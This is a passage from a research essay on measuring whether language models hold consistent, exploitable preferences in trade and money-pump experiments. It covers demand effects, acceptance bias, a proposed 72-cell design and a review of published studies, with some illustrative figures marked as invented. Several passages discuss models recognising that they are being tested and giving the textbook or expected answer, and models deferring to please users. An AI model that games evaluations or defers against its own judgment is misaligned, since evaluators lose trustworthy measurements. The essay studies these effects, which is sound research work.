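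These trials are easy to run, but models may carry out the instruction differently. When Keluskar and colleagues told agents to keep bargaining and never accept, Claude Sonnet 4 ended its negotiations on the first turn. If a model's ordinary refusals differ from this baseline, that is therefore weak evidence that they express a preference.

### Bounding demand effects

All these controls try to reduce hints about what the experimenter wants. When economists can't remove the hints, they can instead give much clearer ones in both directions. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) tested this method on eleven standard tasks with about 19,000 people. Some participants read that the experimenters expected people given these instructions to do more of something than they normally would, and others read that the experimenters expected them to do less. In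 a stronger version, participants read that they would "do us a favor" by doing more, or less.

In one task, the dictator game, people decided how much of one dollar to give to somebody else. With the strong messages, they gave 43% on average when asked to give more and 25% when asked to give less, compared with 28% with no message. If the messages influence people at least as much as any hint in the ordinary instructions, the average amount people would give without any wish to please lies between 25% and 43%. With the weak messages, the range was only 32% to 38%.

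The method depends on two assumptions, which de Quidt and colleagues call Monotonicity and Bounding. Monotonicity means that people don't respond to a message by doing the opposite. Bounding means that the way people would behave with no wish to please the experimenter lies between the results under the two messages.

De Quidt and colleagues' model of how people form beliefs shows when Bounding holds. Let *h* be 1 if the experimenter wants more and −1 if the experimenter wants less. The ordinary instructions contain a hint *h*_L, which the participant thinks is right with probability *p*_L and pure noise otherwise. The message *h*_T has a corresponding probability *p*_T. The participant's average estimate of *h* is then

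(h_L p_L + h_T p_T) / (1 + h_L p_L h_T p_T).

Suppose the ordinary wording of a trade offer hints that the experimenter wants acceptance, with p_L = 0.5. If a message then says that the experimenter hopes for a refusal, p_T = 0.8 gives (0.5 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.4) = −0.5, and the participant now believes the experimenter prefers refusal. But p_T = 0.3 gives (0.5 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.15) = 0.24. The participant still leans towards believing the experimenter wants acceptance, so the acceptance rate under this message is too high to serve as a lower bound. The best message is just informative enough to overcome the hint, because a more informative one only widens the range between the bounds.

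In the experiments, the weak messages produced a gap of 0.13 standard deviations on average, and the strong ones a gap of 0.6. De Quidt and colleagues report in their online appendix that, of 999 people who repeated a task after a strong message, 608 moved in the requested direction, only 47 moved in the opposite direction and the rest did not change. In a later review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem in people.

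For a trade experiment, the weak messages might read as follows. Illustrations:

- "We expect models that read these instructions to accept more trades than they normally would."
- "We expect models that read these instructions to accept fewer trades than they normally would."

Both can be true, since each group reads its own instructions. Suppose the mirrored offers produce these invented acceptance rates:

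| Offer | Message expects fewer | No message | Message expects more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug for pen | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Pen for mug | 27% | 73% | 95% |

Without any wish to please, the model might accept the pen anywhere from 12% to 88% of the time, so the experimenter can learn very little from the acceptance rate alone. The preference is much clearer. In log-odds, the first row is −2, 0 and 2, and the second is −1, 1 and 3. Half the difference is −0.5 in every column, so the model prefers the mug by the same amount whatever the message.

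This conclusion depends on the hidden hints in the original wording being equally strong in both directions. To avoid that assumption, the experimenter pairs the acceptance message for one offer with the refusal message for its mirror image. The half-differences are then (2 − (−1)) / 2 = 1.5 and (−2 − 3) / 2 = −2.5. This range includes zero, so it doesn't show which item the model prefers. Using the same template for both offers is therefore more useful than applying a sophisticated correction afterwards.

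### Why the bounds may be too wide for a model

A person who reads that the experimenter expects more trades can treat it as background information. Developers train assistant models to infer what the user wants from the prompt and do it, so for a model the same sentence is close to an instruction. The model might accept every offer when told that the experimenter expects more trades and refuse every offer when told to expect fewer. The bounds on its acceptance rate would then be 0% and 100%, even if the faint hints in an ordinary offer have hardly any effect. These bounds would still be valid, but they would measure how well the model follows instructions.

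*The Ethics Engine* (2025) compares prompt sensitivity in models with demand effects in people, and reports that the same model's answers can range from libertarian to authoritarian depending on what the user seems to expect. But the study varied the persona in the prompt, which is closer to an instruction than to a hint.

The message may also change the model's preference, which is supposed to stay the same. De Quidt and colleagues warn that Bounding can fail for this reason. A model told that the experimenter expects many trades might infer that the items on offer are good. Monotonicity is doubtful too, since some models in the experiments on factual questions changed their answers less often when challenged more forcefully.

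The result may also depend heavily on how the experimenter words the message. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) compares a standard script for pressuring a model with twelve independently written ones. Three small models collapsed 13, 22 and 29 percentage points less often, on average, under the new scripts than under the standard one. For one of them, Qwen 3.5 4B, the collapse rate under individual scripts ranged from 22 points below the standard script's rate to 8 points above it. An experimenter who used only the standard script would have overestimated how easily all three models usually give way.

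It helps to use several weak messages by different writers and to test them on induced-value trades as well. If a message makes the model accept a swap that plainly lowers its score by $2.50, the message is working as an order, and the bounds it produces are too wide to be useful. An experimenter could also use these trades to calculate how much extra payoff cancels the effect of a user's wish on a model. De Quidt and colleagues made a similar calculation for people, and estimated that pleasing the experimenter was worth as much to their participants as a 20% rise in pay for a dull typing task.

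Correcting for perceived demand is a mistake in some studies. De Quidt and colleagues note that perceived demand can be part of the situation a researcher wants to study, as when employees respond to what an employer seems to expect. It is also part of what a study of exploitability examines.

### Whether any wording is neutral

Probably no wording of an offer is neutral. "Keep" may encourage the model to stay with what it has, "swap" may encourage it to trade, and even a bare price list suggests a shop, where people normally buy things. Giving the model the role of a trader is worse, because the role itself calls for trading. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) notes in a review of earlier work that prompts both specify a task and influence what task the model thinks it has.

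Gaps in the description cause a related problem. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) studied simulated shoppers' demand for 40 products at different prices and found that changing one thing in the prompt also changes the model's assumptions about things the prompt leaves out. In a trade experiment, a model might assume the pen is much better when the fee is five dollars than when it is fifty cents. The fee would then appear to have little effect on acceptance, even if a higher fee would make the model less likely to accept the same pen.

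Gui and Toubia's remedy is to tell the model how the experiment is designed. The experimenter could say that a random draw sets the fee and that the pen is the same at every price. But this makes the prompt look much more like an experiment, and a model that recognises an experiment may try to give the answer it thinks the experimenter wants. The essay *demand characteristics a threat model for reward seeking* argues that models already know how researchers evaluate them before their later training, and that training can reward them for working out what a task is testing. A model that recognises a money pump may refuse the third trade because it knows that refusing is the textbook answer.

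The experimenter can't rule this out but can look for signs of it. De Quidt and colleagues asked their participants what they thought the researchers wanted. In the dictator game, 32% of those who had received no message thought the researchers wanted high giving, compared with 54% after the weak message for more and 23% after the weak message for less. The experimenter can ask a model the same question in a separate copy of the conversation, where it can't affect the trade. If the model names the money pump, its refusals are poor evidence of how it would behave with a real trader. Using unfamiliar items and offering a single trade per conversation make the model less likely to recognize the setup.

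No wording is neutral, so it is better to use several whose biases probably differ. If a model prefers the mug when asked "keep or take", when asked "do you accept", and when it starts with neither item, its preference is unlikely to come from any one wording. Psychologists call such agreement between equivalent versions of a test parallel-forms reliability. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), language models often lack it, because changes as small as different option labels can alter their answers.

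### A design with 72 cells

Three items, such as a mug, a pen and a notebook, allow six swaps: mug to pen, pen to notebook, notebook to mug, and the reverse of each. Two wordings, two option orders and three offerers give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 settings. Each swap appears once in every setting, so the design has 6 × 12 = 72 cells.

Each offer is worded as either "Do you accept?" or "keep or take". The option that completes the trade comes first in half the cells and last in the other half. The offer comes from the eager user, the rival trader or the price list. Everything else stays the same: a fee of fifty cents, a single role, the right to decline without penalty and a new conversation for each offer.

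| Question | Comparison | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two items does the model prefer? | Each swap with its mirror image | 36 pairs |
| Do the preferences form a cycle? | The three half-differences within a setting | 12 circles |
| Does the request for acceptance matter? | "Do you accept?" with "keep or take" | 36 and 36 |
| Does printed order matter? | Trade option first with trade option last | 36 and 36 |
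| Does a user's wish matter? | Eager user with price list | 24 and 24 |
| Does a profit motive matter? | Rival trader with price list | 24 and 24 |

With 50 conversations per cell, the design needs 3,600 conversations for each model. If the acceptance rates are near 50%, the log-odds in a single cell have a standard error of about 0.28. The comparison between wordings averages over many cells, so its standard error is 0.07. The circle sum is less precise, with a standard error of 0.35 in one setting and 0.10 when averaged over all twelve settings. All of these standard errors are larger when acceptance rates are near 0% or 100%.

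A better design uses 20 different sets of three items with 10 conversations per cell, or 14,400 conversations in total, to test whether the results extend beyond mugs and pens. More conversations with the same three items would only make the results for those items more precise.

These invented results illustrate the comparisons. Each entry is an acceptance bias in log-odds, averaged over the swaps and the two orders. The fee affects every entry equally, so its effect cancels when the experimenter compares cells.

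| Wording | Eager user | Rival trader | Price list |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you accept?" | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| "Keep or take" | 1.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

Asking the model whether it accepts, rather than whether it would keep or take, adds 0.6 whoever makes the offer. Under both wordings, the eager user adds 1.5 to the price list's figure and the trader adds only 0.1, so a person's wish for the swap affects this model mainly when that person is the user. If the model valued the three items equally, it would complete a circle of swaps 68% of the time when the user asked whether it accepted, but 11% of the time when it chose between keeping its item and taking one from the price list, even though its preferences among the items are the same in both cases.

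In real results, the effects may not be additive. For example, if the user's influence appeared only under "Do you accept?", the model would be responding to the user's direct request and not to the user's wish as such. The experimenter should therefore check each cell before trusting any average.

Some of the other controls can be added to the main design with little extra work. Offering a null trade at two different fees in each of the twelve settings adds 24 cells and gives an estimate of the model's sensitivity to money. When a study has many groups, De Quidt and colleagues recommend adding demand messages to only some of them. Applying both messages to the twelve keep-or-take cells with a price list adds another 24 cells, for a total of 120. The remaining controls are a few induced-value trades and a few plainly better offers.

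| Pattern of results | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Half-differences have the same signs in all settings and add up to about zero | A stable preference on a single scale, whatever the acceptance bias |
| All three half-differences round the circle have the same sign, in all settings | Cyclic preferences |
| Half-differences change sign with the wording or the offerer | No stable preference, or one that depends on the scene |
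| Half-differences run in a circle for one offerer only | A pitch that is more persuasive in one direction, or a preference specific to that scene |
| Accepts both mirrored offers under "Do you accept?" but not under "keep or take" | A bias towards "yes" or towards agreeing |
| Accepts both mirrored offers when the trade option comes first, and neither when it comes last | Position bias |
| Accepts both mirrored offers from the user but not from the price list | Helpfulness or deference |
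| Accepts both mirrored offers everywhere, and null trades at any fee | A general acceptance bias, with no sensitivity to the fee |
| Refuses ordinary swaps and null trades, but accepts plainly better offers | Reluctance to trade, or indifference combined with a dislike of the fee |
| Refuses everything, including plainly better offers | Refusal by rule, or unwillingness to take part |

Several patterns can occur together. A model can prefer the mug in all twelve settings and still give it away whenever a user asks. The experimenter should then report both findings.

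Two of the readings need further trials. The experimenter can separate reluctance from a dislike of the fee by repeating the swaps at no charge. If the model still refuses both mirrored offers, the fee was not the reason. The experimenter can separate helpfulness from deference by adding a user who hopes the model will keep its item and an expert with nothing to gain from the swap. A helpful model should refuse the swap with that user, while a deferential one should follow the expert.

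## What existing tests on language models show

In most published tests of whether language models choose consistently, researchers collect a model's choices, prices or probabilities and calculate what a trader could gain from the contradictions. They don't offer the model the trades, so a bias toward accepting offers can't affect the results, but the tests also don't show whether the model would agree to the trades.

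### Losses calculated from stated answers

Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) observed that a trader can exploit language models' incoherent probabilities through Dutch books and their intransitive preferences through money pumps. They also tried to fix the problem by post-processing the models' answers. Andrews doesn't say whether any model carried out a trade, who proposed the trades, or whether the models could refuse them. An acceptance bias could have affected the result only if it depended on the models accepting trades.

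*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) applies this kind of calculation to probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar showed 15 models a stock's daily returns over 60 days and asked, in separate conversations, how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. In one set of answers, a model gave 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to one or the other, although the first two figures add up to only 78.33%. A trader can therefore buy a bet on each separate range and sell a bet on the combined one. If each bet pays a third of a dollar, the trader makes just over one cent whatever the stock does.

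The largest guaranteed profit from betting against a model's forecasts averaged about 0.2 cents per dollar bet for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, although the 15 models differed little in accuracy. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise the profit tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar treat the profit purely as a measure of incoherence, because nobody can trade against these forecasts.

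The philosophical paper *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any system that predicts the next word must have intransitive preferences, so a trader can pump it, and no experiments are needed to establish that it is vulnerable. Even if the argument is sound, it guarantees only that a cycle exists somewhere, and the cycles could be rare or tiny. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, for example, showed none in Buchanan and Foster's corrected portfolio choices.

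### Preference cycles among playing cards

Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, looked for cycles in the choices GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 made between cards from Dominion, a game in which players buy cards to improve their decks. They gave each model a state of the game and asked which of two cards it would rather have, repeating this for every pair in each of 50 random sets of six cards. GPT-4's answers contained far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo's.

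The models probably didn't cycle through lack of understanding of the game, because when one card was strictly better than the other, GPT-4 chose it in all 400 trials and GPT-3.5-turbo chose it in 389.

The number of cycles is a poor measure of inconsistency, however. Suppose a model ranks six cards in a perfect order, except for one reversed answer. Reversing the answer for the first and second cards produces a different order with no cycles, while reversing the answer for the first and last cards creates 15 cycles. A better measure is the smallest number of answers that would have to change to remove every cycle. Lucassen and colleagues considered this measure but report that they could not compute it for graphs as large as theirs. Six cards have only 720 possible orders, so a program could try them all.

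Position bias may also have added cycles. The researchers describe filling in every off-diagonal entry of a card-by-card table, which means asking about each pair twice. If the two questions listed the cards in opposite orders and both answers counted, a model that always picked the first card would prefer each card to every other. With six cards, that produces 409 cycles, the maximum. A difference in position bias could then explain part of the difference between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.

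Lucassen and colleagues next told each model about a cycle in its preferences and asked whether it wanted to remove the cycle or, in half the cases, whether it wanted to keep it. They used three phrasings of the question, each in both versions. GPT-4 chose to remove the cycle 100% of the time under all six prompts. A bias towards "yes" can't explain this, because GPT-4 must have said yes to removing the cycle and no to keeping it. GPT-3.5-turbo didn't always remove the cycle.

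Deference remains a possible explanation. A person who points out a cycle and asks whether to keep it probably thinks something is wrong with it, and GPT-4 may have deferred to that view. It may also have known the money-pump argument from its training data. The researchers could have tested whether the question itself influenced the answer by asking it about a sensible preference, such as Silver over Copper, which GPT-4 always got right. A model that offered to remove that preference too would be responding to the question rather than to the cycle.

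### Inconsistencies that are not cycles

Two further studies used forced choices between items and tested for several kinds of inconsistency, only one of which is a cycle. These invented choice rates show how the conditions differ:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority cycle? | Strong stochastic transitivity? | Possible mixture of orders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 90% | No | Satisfied | Yes |
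| 80% | 80% | 65% | No | Violated | Yes |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | No | Violated | No |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | Yes | Violated | Yes |

A majority cycle means that the agent usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Strong stochastic transitivity is stricter, since it also requires the agent to pick A over C at least as often as the larger of the other two rates. The last column asks whether an agent that draws a complete, transitive order at random before each choice could produce the figures. For three items, this requires

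0 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are now outdated. The models chose between gambles such as a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 and an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75. The study collected 60,000 choices, using five sets of gambles and six ways of writing the numbers. It tested each combination of version, set and format for a majority cycle and for the mixture condition, for a total of 600 tests.

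Song and colleagues found substantial evidence of a violation in only 11 tests. Ten were violations of the mixture condition and one was a majority cycle. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, which Meta had trained to be helpful in conversation, and none from the base versions. Seven of the 11 came from a single model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and six came from the one format that combined percentages with dollar signs. This concentration weakens the case that assistant training made the models' preferences less orderly, though Song and colleagues suggest that it may have.

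The base models may also have passed without having any preferences. Song and colleagues pooled the two orders in which they presented each pair, so a model that always picked the first gamble, or answered at random, would choose each gamble about 50% of the time. Rates of 50% contain no clear cycle and easily satisfy the mixture condition, and the analysis consistently favoured the mixture account for the base models. The researchers would have to analyse the two orders separately to find out whether training disturbed a preference or created one.

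*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) gives stronger evidence of inconsistency. The researchers gave seven open-weight models four tasks of 50 items each: choosing which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. They labelled the options with random letters, showed every pair in both orders and varied the wording of the instructions. Violations of strong stochastic transitivity persisted even within a single wording and a single order, so pooling across wordings and orders can't be the cause.

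Some of these violations were cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. But the test measures the average size of all violations, including those like the second row of the table, where A still usually beats C. A trader can't profit from such a violation by following the majority choices, because the model would usually refuse to swap A for C.

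The factual tasks show that such violations need not involve preferences. DeepSeek-R1 14B sometimes answered as if Denver were one of the three largest US cities, and more often as if it were near the bottom of the list of 50. Of the groups of three that included Denver, 13.8% violated the condition, compared with 5.7% on average. The model was confused about Denver's size. Confusion about which of two pens is better could produce the same kind of violation in a preference test.

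The researchers' explanation is that a model draws on several preference orders, each of them consistent. An experimenter could test what this implies for money pumps. Suppose a model uses the orders ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, which gives the last row of the table, and the fee is too small to affect its choices. A trader who starts the model with A offers C, then B, then A. If the model picks a new order for each offer, it accepts all three with a probability of (2/3)³, or about 30%. If it keeps one order for the whole conversation, it never accepts all three. Testing each trade in a separate conversation would make this second kind of model look exploitable, even though a trader could not exploit it within a single conversation.

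The mixture doesn't explain all the violations, though. It fits OLMo 3 7B's answers about half-lives with a single order, yet those answers violated the condition by an average of almost eight percentage points more than random error would produce. Something else must cause these violations, perhaps errors that depend on the particular pair.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In May 2026, an experimenter tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5 for the preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic had found in people. In each of 25,920 separate calls, a model either chose between a safer bet with a small prize and a riskier one with a large prize, or named a selling price for one of them.

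Let p be the share of choices that favour the safer bet, and q the probability that the model prices the safer bet higher. If one pairs choices and prices at random, they disagree at a rate of

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

This rate is 50% for a model that chooses and prices entirely at random, so a high rate alone proves little. A more informative measure is |p − q|, the smallest disagreement possible under any pairing of the answers.

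| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Total disagreement | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Disagreement that no pairing could remove | 34.2% | 27.1% |

Most of the disagreement runs in the same direction as in people, and much of it remains under any pairing. An acceptance bias can't explain it, because the model only named prices and chose between bets. An endowment effect is also an unlikely cause, because if it raised both selling prices by the same amount or proportion, the same bet would still have the higher price.

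This is probably the best evidence that recent models have preferences a trader could in principle exploit, but it has two weaknesses. The models named selling prices, whereas Lichtenstein's money pump began with a purchase, and a model might not pay as much for a bet as it would ask when selling it. The bets have also been famous since the 1970s, so the models may have reproduced a pattern learned from descriptions of the original experiments.

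### Accepting jobs and payments

Two studies did let models accept or decline. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve working paper, tested open-weight models on a job-search problem that economists call the McCall model. A worker receives a random wage offer and either accepts it for good or rejects it and waits for another. More patient workers hold out for higher wages. The researchers used the models' decisions to infer a discount factor β, the value today of a dollar received one period later.

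The worker should accept any wage above a threshold w*, given by

w* = c + β/(1 − β) · E[max(w − w*, 0)],

where c is the worker's income while searching, w is the next offer and E stands for the average over possible offers. Suppose that every wage from $0 to $100 is equally likely and c is zero. The threshold is then about $63 for β = 0.9 and $27 for β = 0.5. If a model accepts everything above $27, the formula implies that it is impatient. But it could equally be a patient model with an acceptance bias strong enough to lower its threshold by $36.

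Offers in the McCall job-search model are random draws, so a tendency to please the user has less chance to affect the answer than when a user proposes a swap. A language model could still be biased towards the word "accept", and Cook and colleagues warn that in economic simulations generally, a model may give up the best strategy for an answer likely to please the user. They found the job-search decisions harder to reconcile with consistent preferences than the same models' decisions about dividing money. An acceptance bias that varied with the wording could contribute to this difference. A job search has no mirrored offer, but the researchers could compare answers to "Do you accept?" and "Do you keep searching?".

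*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) reports an experiment that offered models between €0.10 and €1,000 to put up with an inconvenience, such as waiting or pain. It defines a model's price as the payment the model accepts half the time. For pain at half the tolerable level, four models began to accept at between €1 and €5, GPT-4o did so at almost €150, and Mixtral refused every offer. If avoiding the discomfort is worth u euros to a model, its price under the acceptance formula is u − a/b. A low price can therefore mean either that the model gives the pain little weight or that it accepts offers easily.

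One result counts against a general readiness to accept. When the researchers asked for explanations, models often described an offer of money for no waiting as suspicious, which a model inclined to accept every offer would have no reason to do.

### The same questions for every test

With the possible exception of Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper's work, none of these tests exchanged one item for another.

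| Test | Who made an offer? | Could the model decline? | Reversed or mirrored? | Could an acceptance bias alone produce the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Only if the models had to accept the trades |
| Andrews and Sarkar | Nobody | No bet to decline | The calculation allows bets either way | No |
| Lucassen and colleagues | Nobody | No, the model had to pick a card | "Keep" and "remove" versions of the follow-up | No |
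| Song and colleagues | Nobody | No, the model had to pick a gamble | Both orders, pooled | No |
| *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* | Nobody | No, the model had to pick an item | Both orders, also analysed separately | No |
| Choices and prices, May 2026 | Nobody | No | Both orders equally often | No |
| Cook and colleagues | A random draw, in the McCall model | Yes | The McCall model has no reverse offer | Yes, it would look like impatience |
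| *Cash or Comfort?* | The scenario in the prompt | Yes | Prices come from offers of payment only | Yes, it would look like a low price |

### Why a stronger model may lose less

Researchers often compare weaker and stronger models on such tests, but if they use the loss in a money pump as the score, a smaller loss can have very different causes. For example, with the earlier values of b = 1 and a fee of fifty cents, a weaker model with cyclic preferences and no acceptance bias completes the circle 24% of the time. The table shows three ways a stronger model could bring this down to about 3%. The circle sum comes from mirrored offers in separate conversations, where a single swap doesn't look like a money pump.

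| Change in the stronger model | Completes the circle | Circle sum | Accepts a free null trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the weaker model) | 24% | 3 | 50% |
| Its preferences become transitive | 2.9% | 0 | 50% |
| Its acceptance bias falls to −1.3 | 3.0% | 3 | 21% |
| It recognises the pump in 88% of runs and refuses the last trade | 2.9% | 3 | 50% |

Only the first change makes the model's preferences more coherent. The second could come from the model getting better at resisting the user's wishes, and the third from its having read about money pumps. A researcher who recorded only the loss would see the same improvement in all three cases.

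Some evidence supports each cause. Andrews cites Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility, but adds that later stress tests by Ajayi and colleagues found substantial incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between models' coherence and their accuracy as forecasters. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* reports more mixed results. Gemma 4 31B had smaller violations than the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B in all four tasks. Qwen 3.6 35B did better than Qwen 2.5 14B on jokes and cities, but its average violation in the moral dilemmas was 8.6 percentage points above chance, compared with 3.9 for the older model.

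Extra reasoning also makes answers less random, which is different from making preferences more consistent. In the experiment with bets, total disagreement fell by 17.7 points at the highest reasoning setting, but the part that no pairing could remove fell by only 7.1, so more than half of the gain came from steadier answers. A steadier model isn't necessarily safer, because a trader can exploit a reversal more reliably if the model repeats it every time.

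Saadat and Nemzer's comparison of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that resistance to pressure varies even between models of similar ability. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that answers to preference questions become more human-like as models become larger or more advanced. If that extends to the endowment effect, a stronger model would be more reluctant to trade and would lose less money because of a human bias, not greater resistance to pressure. Horton and colleagues' results on status-quo bias suggest the opposite, though they come from only two pairs of models.

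More capable models are probably more likely to recognise a test. Cook and colleagues saw recent models refer to known results from game theory and behavioural economics in their written reasoning, and also cite an experiment in which the more advanced models often identified the game they were playing and recalled the correct strategy. The money pump is a textbook example, so a stronger model is more likely to know how it ends.

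Published data can separate some of these causes, but seldom for the same model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* and Buchanan and Foster's experiment both use forced choices to measure coherence without any pressure to agree, and both include Gemma 4 31B. Huang's moral dilemmas measure biases in yes-or-no answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears in both Huang's data and Buchanan and Foster's. Its portfolio choices are orderly, but it has a lasting yes-no bias, so one can't infer either property from the other.

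Researchers need a model's written reasoning to detect whether it recognises the puzzle. Cook and colleagues could inspect this reasoning because their models were open. They could search it for mentions of money pumps or transitivity and compare the trades with and without such mentions. A model may recognise the puzzle without mentioning it, in which case the comparison would understate the effect of recognition. The seven models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* are also open, so anyone can offer them mirrored trades and check whether the models with the smallest violations also lose the least money.
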